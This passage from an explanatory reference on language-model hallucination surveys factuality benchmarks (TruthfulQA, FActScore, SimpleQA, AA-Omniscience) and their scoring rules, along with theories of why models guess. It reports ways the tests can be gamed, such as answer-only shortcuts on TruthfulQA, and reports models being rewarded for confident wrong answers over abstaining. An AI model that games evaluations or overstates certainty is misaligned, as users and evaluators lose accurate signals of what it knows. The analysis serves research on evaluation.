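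By January 2025 the trend had reversed. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models often had the highest scores, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version of the test. They attribute much of the change to later training that rewards truthful answers, though scores also seemed to rise with size among models that had only had pretraining. Those models still scored well below chatbots of similar general ability. The authors think scores depend on both knowledge and a tendency to answer truthfully, so if every developer instilled that tendency, the remaining differences would mostly reflect knowledge.

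Scores are also uncertain because of contamination, which occurs when a test's questions and answers are in a model's training data. Lin's team published TruthfulQA in 2021, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that developers may target it or similar questions in later training. A model may therefore answer the mirror question correctly because it has learned to reject that superstition, but still repeat a misconception that isn't in the test, so a high score doesn't show that the model is generally truthful.

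Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that the multiple-choice format had a separate fault, since a program could often find the right option without seeing the question. Each question has only one correct option, so any option that would make another one true must be wrong. For example, "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" implies "Yes, water can be turned into wine", so the first must be wrong. Picking the option that differs most from the others also worked well. Turner calculated that such tricks could reach 79.6% accuracy. His own program got about two thirds of the questions right, compared with 22% for guessing.

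Evans and colleagues responded with a version that pairs each correct answer with one false answer of similar length and form. They found that nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the original set, and took this as a sign that the models had not relied on the tricks. This is weak evidence because guesses are more likely to be right when there are fewer options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five.

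The new version has shortcuts too. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that doesn't see the question and looks only at features such as an answer's length, its hedging and whether it begins with a negation. It identified the true answer 68.9% of the time. A quarter of true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. After the researchers removed 314 of the 790 pairs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, close to chance. Fourteen open models kept nearly the same ranking on the remaining pairs (a correlation of 0.915), so the shortcuts probably had little effect on which models scored higher. The same features separated genuine from hallucinated answers almost perfectly in part of HaluEval, another popular test, mainly because the answers differed in length.

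### FActScore: a biography one claim at a time

TruthfulQA gives one verdict on each answer, which works for a sentence but not for a page of text with forty correct details and three wrong ones. Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to score long answers by the share of their claims that a reference supports. They asked models to write biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. The procedure is:

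1. The model writes the biography.
2. A second language model splits it into atomic claims.
3. A person, or a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages and passes them to a model judge, decides whether Wikipedia supports each claim.
4. The evaluator divides the number of supported claims by the total, and averages the result over all the people the model agreed to write about.

Suppose a model writes this about one of the designers of the Forth Bridge:

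> John Fowler was an English civil engineer born in Leeds in 1817. He designed the Forth Bridge with Benjamin Baker, worked on London's Metropolitan Railway and enjoyed chess.

| Atomic claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| John Fowler was English. | Yes |
| John Fowler was a civil engineer. | Yes |
| John Fowler was born in Leeds. | No, he was born in Sheffield |
| John Fowler was born in 1817. | Yes |
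| John Fowler designed the Forth Bridge. | Yes |
| Benjamin Baker worked with him on the design. | Yes |
| John Fowler worked on the Metropolitan Railway. | Yes |
| John Fowler enjoyed chess. | No, assuming Wikipedia does not mention it |

The score is 6/8, or 75%. The claim about chess counts against the model even if it is true, because FActScore measures agreement with Wikipedia. The score also gives every claim equal weight, although a wrong birthplace would matter more to most readers than an invented hobby.

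In the first human evaluation, InstructGPT scored 42%, the newer ChatGPT 58%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71%. The best automatic versions of the evaluation came within about two percentage points of the human scores for a model overall. Their verdicts on individual claims were less reliable, but wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in an average.

### LongFact, SAFE and F1 at K

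A model can get a FActScore of 100% by writing only "John Fowler was a civil engineer." The test also covers only biographies. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Jerry Wei addressed both problems with LongFact, a set of 2,280 GPT-4-generated prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, a program for checking the answers.

SAFE splits an answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the prompt. For every remaining claim, a language model sends a series of queries to Google Search and decides whether the results support it.

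The team also added a measure of how much correct information an answer contains. If S is the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported claims a reader would want:

precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

F1 at K is zero if no claim is supported. If K is 10 and SAFE's verdicts on the Fowler biography match those in the table above, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The one-sentence answer has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is only 0.18.

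The result depends heavily on K. The team reported scores for K = 64 and K = 178, and at K = 64 the Fowler biography would score only 0.17. A high K rewards long answers, even if they are padded with obvious facts, so this measure suits a request for a detailed report better than a quick question.

Among thirteen models from several companies, larger ones generally scored higher. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76, but they had built SAFE. Some disagreements probably involved no mistake, because the annotators had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE could search the web. OpenAI was still using both LongFact and FActScore in August 2025, when it reported that GPT-5 made several times fewer factual errors on them than its earlier model o3.

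### SimpleQA: short questions with one answer

Checking long answers takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can change the score. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) avoided most of these steps with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with short answers that should not change. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The team's leader, Jason Wei, is not the Wei who worked on LongFact.

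One person wrote each question and its answer, and another answered it independently. The team kept the question only if the two answers matched. The writer also had to confirm that at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A language model grades each new answer against the key as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers checked 300 graded answers themselves and disagreed with only two of the grades.

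GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. The question writers had selected questions that similar models got wrong, so these figures do not estimate how often GPT-4o misled its users. The researchers also found that models overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage. They do not claim that a good score on short questions predicts accuracy in long answers.

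### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

SimpleQA separates wrong answers from abstentions, so an evaluator has to decide how to weigh them. Suppose that on 100 questions model A gets 40 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 40, while model B gets 45 right and 55 wrong. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which simplifies to:

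F = 2 × right / (all questions + questions attempted)

For A this is 80/160 = 0.50, and for B it is 90/200 = 0.45.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 45% | B |
| Correct answers as a share of those attempted | 67% | 45% | A |
| SimpleQA F-score | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | −10 | A |

Accuracy does not reflect B's 35 extra false answers. A model can score higher on accuracy while making more false statements, as OpenAI's o3 did on PersonQA, a test about public figures.

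The F-score still rewards some guessing. Another guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score, which is 25% for model A. If A guessed on the 40 questions it had skipped and got 30% of them right, it would have 52 right answers and 48 wrong ones. Its F-score would rise from 0.50 to 0.52, while its right answers minus its wrong ones would fall from 20 to 4.

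Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and suggest another score, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong one. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above p/(1 + p). That threshold is 50% when p is 1 and 90% when p is 9. The evaluator has to choose p, but the choice hardly affects how A and B rank, because B comes first only if p is below 1/7.

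With real models the choice matters more. These are some of the first SimpleQA results, with right minus wrong calculated from the published percentages:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
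| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku scores higher than GPT-4o when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, although it answered only about one question in twenty correctly. A model that declined every question would score zero, which is higher than all four models. This score measures the harm from false answers better than the F-score does, but it needs to appear beside accuracy to show whether a model is useful.

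### Wrong answer keys and SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA's researchers had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and examined the answers that differed from the benchmark's. They estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, and others had more than one right answer or reputable sources that disagreed. For example, two well-known websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

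Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found further problems. The original set had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model could gain or lose almost three percentage points on this subject alone. The team, from Google, reduced the set as follows:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
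| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting answers | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 |

The fifth step removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%. That is four times the original estimate of the error rate, but the two figures are not comparable because the team had earlier preferred questions that three leading models all answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong answer key is especially likely to meet that condition. Any test that selects for difficulty in this way will collect faulty questions unless someone checks them.

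Haas and colleagues also corrected the grading. According to the key, 2,111,578 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. One model answered 2,111,532, and the original judge marked it wrong. The new key gives an acceptable range for about half of the numeric answers. This change alone raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. That is a larger difference than the 0.4 points between GPT-5 and o3 in the final results:

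| Model | Right | Attempted | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 98.9% | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 94.6% | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 51.6% | 99.3% | 51.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 99.3% | 39.9 | −19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 4 ranked seventh of thirteen models by F-score, but would rank fourth by the number of correct answers minus incorrect ones. A Google model scored highest on the test, which Google had revised, but it also scored highest on the original questions. GPT-4o and two Claude models scored significantly lower on the revised questions than on the originals. This is probably partly because GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model had been used to filter questions for difficulty.

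These results are for models answering without search. With web access, GPT-5 Thinking scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. If 3% of the questions are faulty, a perfect system would score about 97%, so there is almost no room for improvement. HalluHard's creators cite this saturation as a reason for building their test of longer conversations. Haas and colleagues also report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, and recommend that benchmark only for testing recall.

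### AA-Omniscience: professional knowledge and a penalty for errors

SimpleQA asks mostly about obscure trivia, and its F-score lets models benefit from some guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, addressed both points in *AA-Omniscience*. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tested them on leading models and removed questions that were too easy or ambiguous. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

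The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, where the key is 24.8, "25" is partially correct. The main scores are:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

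The index is the penalty score from SimpleQA with p = 1. The team chose a penalty partly because Adam Kalai and colleagues had argued that ordinary scoring encourages guessing. Model A from the earlier example would have an index of 20 and a hallucination rate of 33% (20 of the 60 questions it did not get right), while Model B would have an index of −10 and a hallucination rate of 100%.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025 scored above zero. In the table, figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

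| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, even though it gave more wrong answers than correct ones, about 22 versus 16 per 100 questions. Its rate is low because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model could work well with a search tool, since it often detects when it needs one.

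General ability predicted these results poorly. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, scored higher than several newer models that did better on other kinds of tests. Different companies' models also led in different fields, so a law firm and a software company might reasonably choose different ones.

The launch results are over a year old and cover models from 2025 or earlier, but Artificial Analysis updates its public leaderboard as new models appear. The scores barely changed when the team repeated the test, but repetition can't reveal errors in the answer key, which are a bigger concern here because a program wrote the questions. Some of the difference between models may come from how closely they follow the instruction to abstain. A user who doesn't give that instruction may get more guesses.

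*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), published a month later, includes a closed-book test called FACTS Parametric, whose questions reflect the interests of many users rather than obscure topics such as coal coke. Every answer is in Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a failure of recall than a sign that the model never had the information. But the developers kept only questions that were difficult for models, so the share of wrong answers is still probably higher than in everyday use.

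## Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

The SimpleQA results showed that models often give a wrong answer when they could decline to answer. Researchers have proposed many causes for these errors, which Lamba and colleagues sort into problems with the training data, the training procedure and the way the software generates text. Flawed data is the most obvious cause. A model may repeat a misconception or an outdated fact, and a corpus with a Western slant can lead it to suggest ravioli and whiskey in reply to Arabic prompts. But flawed data can't explain why a model invents an answer that no document contains instead of saying "I don't know".

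### Training text that goes beyond the source

An early explanation, from Maynez and colleagues, is that summarisation systems learn to add details because the human-written summaries in their training data contain details missing from the source. For example, a system that has learned to supply politicians' first names will give a little-known politician a likely first name, which may be wrong. This does not explain why some translation systems produced sentences unrelated to the text they were translating.

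*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) tested another explanation for those failures. During training, a translation system predicts each word from the source sentence and the preceding words of a human translation. In use, it predicts each word from the source sentence and its own previous words, which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich suspected that it makes a system rely too much on its own previous words and too little on the source, so that one bad word leads to more.

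Researchers trained German-to-English systems on medical text and had native German speakers judge the output. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The rate was 1% to 2% on medical text and 33% to 35% on other text, which consisted of legal documents, film subtitles, the Koran, and computer manuals and similar material. One system translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a medicine leaflet.

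The team then compared the probabilities a system assigned to correct translations with those it assigned to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translations were clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that the two were about equally probable, so once a system had begun a wrong translation, the probabilities did little to return it to the correct one.

To reduce exposure bias, Wang and Sennrich trained the systems further on their own output. For each source sentence x, a system produced four candidate translations, and the training procedure minimised their expected loss:

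risk = Σ P(candidate | x) × loss(candidate, human translation)

The loss was lower for candidates that resembled the human translation. Hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 35% to 29% for one system and from 33% to 26% for another. Most hallucinations remained, so exposure bias is at best a partial explanation. Reducing exposure bias may not account for all of the improvement, because the new procedure also scored whole translations instead of single words.

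### Teaching a model to state what it has not learned

In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University made a similar argument about chatbots, in which the facts a model stored during pretraining take the place of the source article. Suppose a person writes "1890" as the example answer to a question about the Forth Bridge. If the model has stored that date, fine-tuning on the example teaches it to state something it has learned. If it hasn't, the example teaches it to guess a year, and repeated examples may teach it to guess in general. Conversely, training a model to reply "I don't know" about a fact it has stored teaches it to withhold answers. The person writing the examples usually can't tell which facts the model has stored.

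Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had been through pretraining only. They first estimated which facts it had stored. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly drawn answers to each prompt. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

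| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only some random draws right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

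The team fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, the unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them from the training set changed the results very little. After 50 passes, when the model had learned every example, accuracy was lower, and lowest for the copies trained on the most unknown facts.

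A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the facts in the set are known and the model has learned all of those and a tenth of the unknown ones, K is 0.5, U is 0.05 and the predicted accuracy is 40.1%. Once the model has learned everything, U is 0.5 and the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

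The damage was greatest for the copy trained only on unknown facts. Between the early stopping point and the end of training, its accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The model had answered these questions correctly every time before fine-tuning.

These results support Schulman and Goldberg's practical advice, but they only partly confirm the explanation. The test had no option to abstain, so Gekhman and colleagues counted lower accuracy as more hallucination. The model may have learned a habit of inventing answers, or the new facts may have interfered with its recall of old ones. The study also covers only one model and short questions. It does give developers two remedies, stopping training early or removing the unknown facts. But removing everything except the highly known facts is a mistake, because a copy of the model trained only on "maybe known" facts reached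 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for one trained only on highly known facts.

### Facts that appear once

Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation if models already invent facts after pretraining. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued that pretrained models will do so even if every sentence in the corpus is true. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a rule.

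Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, of which 800 are about famous people whose birthdays appear repeatedly and 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus does not contain that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the corpus lacks. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

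If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should state a false birthday at least about 20% of the time. Pretraining pushes the model to produce each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in the source of that data, so about 20% of the birthdays it states should be ones it has never seen. It can't work these out, and a guess has only one chance in 365 of being right.

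With at least 99% probability, according to Kalai and Vempala's simplest result:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / possible false statements) − 7/√n

M is the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once, and n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's output departs from the frequencies in natural text. Calibration here refers to how often the model produces a piece of information, not its stated confidence in an answer. The third term is tiny when there are vastly more ways to be wrong than right, and the last term accounts for chance variation in which documents end up in the corpus.

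Kalai and Vempala also showed that writing one word at a time, which some researchers had blamed for hallucination, is not a statistical cause of errors. Any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as a product of next-word probabilities, as in the formula for a passage of text given earlier in this reference. Writing word by word may still cause trouble for models with limited computing capacity.

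### From judging an answer to producing one

The earlier result did not cover questions or abstentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues added both in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, and derived the result from a more general one. They compared producing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid.

The judging task uses a mixture in which half the examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training source, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. If E is the set of plausible errors and |E| is their number, the rule is to label a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. With V as the set of valid texts:

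error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and the misjudgement rate is the share of the mixture that the model labels wrongly. The miscalibration, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces texts it labels valid and how often those same texts occur in the training source.

An example with invented numbers shows why the inequality holds. Suppose the model labels 5% of the errors as valid and 15% of the valid texts as errors. Half the mixture is errors and half is valid texts, so the misjudgement rate is 10%.

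1. The model gives each error that it labels valid a probability above 1/|E|. These make up 5% of all errors, so together they account for at least 5% of the model's output.
2. The valid texts that it labels as errors make up 15% of the training source. If δ is zero, texts from the low-probability group must also make up 15% of the model's output.
3. Each valid text in that group has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all of them together can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the 15% must be errors.

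The total is at least twice the misjudgement rate minus a small correction, |V|/|E|. Here, that lower bound is 20% minus |V|/|E|, and it falls by δ if δ is not zero.

For question answering, the correction is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the correction is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

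A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the result because its δ is large. If 90% of the responses in the training source give a real answer, δ is 0.9 and the bound falls below zero. Pretraining works against such a model because the model fits the training text badly. If a model assigns too much or too little probability to the texts it labels valid, scaling that probability down or up would reduce the training loss. Training therefore tends to bring δ close to zero.

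### How much the birthday example proves

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues give a more specific bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the training data, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million. For ten thousand it is negative, so it doesn't rule out any error rate. The claim of "at least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large datasets. The researchers also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate in this idealised setting is barely above s, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

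The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors.
- Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and there is only one way to write it.
- The test questions come from the same source as the training questions, in the same proportions.
- The model is close to calibrated.

Critics can fairly object that real facts are less tidy. A surname may hint at a person's nationality, and a document may state the same fact in many ways. The reply in both papers is that a lower bound should use the easiest case, since errors in the data or unfamiliar questions would usually make a model hallucinate more. This answers the complaint about clean data well, but it is less convincing for facts that follow partial patterns, because a model can use those patterns to guess better than chance.

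The 2023 proof also needs assumptions about statements missing from the training data. *Innovation* (2026), which derives further bounds of this kind, notes that one version of the result no longer gives a meaningful bound once the corpus passes a certain size. Kalai and Vempala avoided this limit with an extra assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

Kalai and Vempala's result doesn't explain some of the best-known hallucinations. Most books and articles appear many times in a large corpus, in reference lists, catalogues and authors' web pages, so they found no statistical reason for a model to invent references to them. They suggested that the model's limited capacity might be the cause. They also found no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or for errors about a supplied document, which a system can check against the text. The result can't explain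 the false citations in court filings and scientific papers unless the works are obscure.

The broader 2025 result covers more of these cases because a model can misjudge validity for many reasons. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. A better model can get the count right without seeing the answer in its training data because the number of Ds is not an arbitrary fact.

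Both papers reject the idea that every language model must hallucinate. A program could avoid it by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Other researchers' proofs that hallucination is unavoidable rest on different assumptions. The bound here applies to models that have only been through pretraining. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A finished chatbot could therefore have an error rate below the bound, and the bound alone does not explain why so many still guess.

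### Why guessing wins points

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1, and leaving abstention at zero. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

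p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

If a model's confidence in its answer is p and the confidence threshold is t, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold.

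For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and abstaining is better. (The preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a misprint.)

With t = 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, so the expected score for answering is p, the probability of being right. Any answer with some chance of being correct therefore beats abstaining. Even guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

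SimpleQA's researchers had suggested this kind of penalty in 2024, and some school examinations have long used one. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. They want evaluators to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adapt to it. If the threshold is hidden, the ranking of models depends on which threshold the evaluator chose, whereas a model given the threshold could do well at any setting. They also want the established benchmarks to use such penalties, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

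"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; SWE-bench, which asks models to repair real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates responses from 1 to 10. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that an abstention could score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination. Language models grade the answers in four of the ten benchmarks, so a convincing wrong answer may sometimes earn a point.

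### o4-mini and a GPT-5 model on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the preprint, gives their SimpleQA results as shares of all questions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
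| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Right minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the GPT-5 model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put the GPT-5 model first. At t = 0.75, where each wrong answer loses 3 points, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and the GPT-5 model −56. Both would still do worse than a model that declined every question, so even the more cautious one answered too often for such a test.

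The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that accuracy tests made o4-mini guess. It also counts slightly against the strongest form of the argument, since OpenAI released the more cautious model while the major benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

Tests plausibly influence how models behave, because developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, algorithms and which version of a model to release. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, described a more direct route in the company's online magazine, IBM Think. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for correct answers and gives it nothing for abstaining, so training itself favours guessing. But the 2025 paper does not include an experiment that trains the same model under two scoring rules. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk published by the research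 organisation FAR.AI. Other researchers have since tested the argument more directly by basing training rewards on it.

### Would users accept "I don't know"?

Soon after the preprint appeared, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that users would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer, and that estimating confidence for every reply would take too much computing power for a consumer service.

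The Radboud University experiment gives some support to the objection about users. Errors hardly lowered readers' ratings, so a company may gain little from a model that abstains. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, argues that the industry can't change what its benchmarks reward without revising the promises that drove its growth. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either.

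The proposed scoring does not require that much caution, however. A trivia app could set t at 0.3 and a medical service at 0.95, and because the question states the penalty, a model can still guess when guesses are welcome. The GPT-5 model's 52% abstention rate is also a poor guide to everyday use, because SimpleQA's writers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong. Xing and Storchan only predict how many refusals users would tolerate, and finding out would take experiments with real users.

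OpenAI replies that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge how reliable its answer is. This holds for a model that learns in training when to abstain, because abstaining then takes no more computation than any other reply. Methods that check an answer after the model has produced it need more. The researchers later tested one in which a model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree, which takes three calls to the model instead of one.

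A developer could also try changing pretraining to penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong continuation. Santosh Vempala told IBM Think that this might harm the model in other ways, because researchers do not fully understand why the standard objective works so well.

### The *Nature* version and the response from benchmarks

On 22 April 2026, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It keeps the lower bound and the incentive argument, and correctly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 3 points. The researchers now call a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric" question. They also describe an equivalent rule that may be easier to follow, in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns nothing.

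The new version adds an experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first normally and then with the method that compares two answers and abstains if they disagree. The method reduced wrong answers for every model but also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics give developers a reason to adopt such methods. The experiment is better evidence than the comparison with o4-mini because each model was compared with itself. However, it still concerns which method a developer would choose and does not measure how training under a different score changes a model.

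The proposal has passed peer review but has not become standard practice. The *Nature* paper still describes binary grading as the norm, and there is little sign that the main scoring methods have changed for the benchmarks in the original review. Most of the change has come through separate tests. AA-Omniscience uses a penalty that corresponds to t = 0.5. HalluHard, which The Decoder covered in early 2026, measures hallucinations in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Both tests supplement the accuracy benchmarks, an approach that Kalai and colleagues expected to fall short.

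Even a careful scoring scheme can lose its effect. SimpleQA counts abstentions separately, but Kalai and colleagues note that developers often use accuracy as its headline figure.

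## Giving the model documents and search

A developer can have software look up relevant documents and put them in the model's input, rather than rely on what the model learned in training. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It gives the model a text to be faithful to, even when the question didn't include one, and it lets the answer cite sources that a reader can check.

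### How retrieval works and where it fails

A typical system handles the question "When did the Forth Bridge open?" in five steps:

1. The software turns the question into a search query. If the user wrote only "When did it open?", a language model has to work out from the conversation what "it" means, and may pick the wrong bridge.
2. A search program finds the passages that best match the query. It may look for shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both methods can return text that resembles the question but concerns something else.
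3. The software adds the best few passages to the model's input. It usually has to cut long documents into pieces first, and a piece may lack the sentence that names the bridge.
4. The model writes an answer. The probability of each token now depends on the passages, but it still depends on the model's training too, so the model can misread a passage or ignore it.
5. The model adds a citation. This is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it can point to the wrong page.

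The same question can therefore go wrong in quite different ways:

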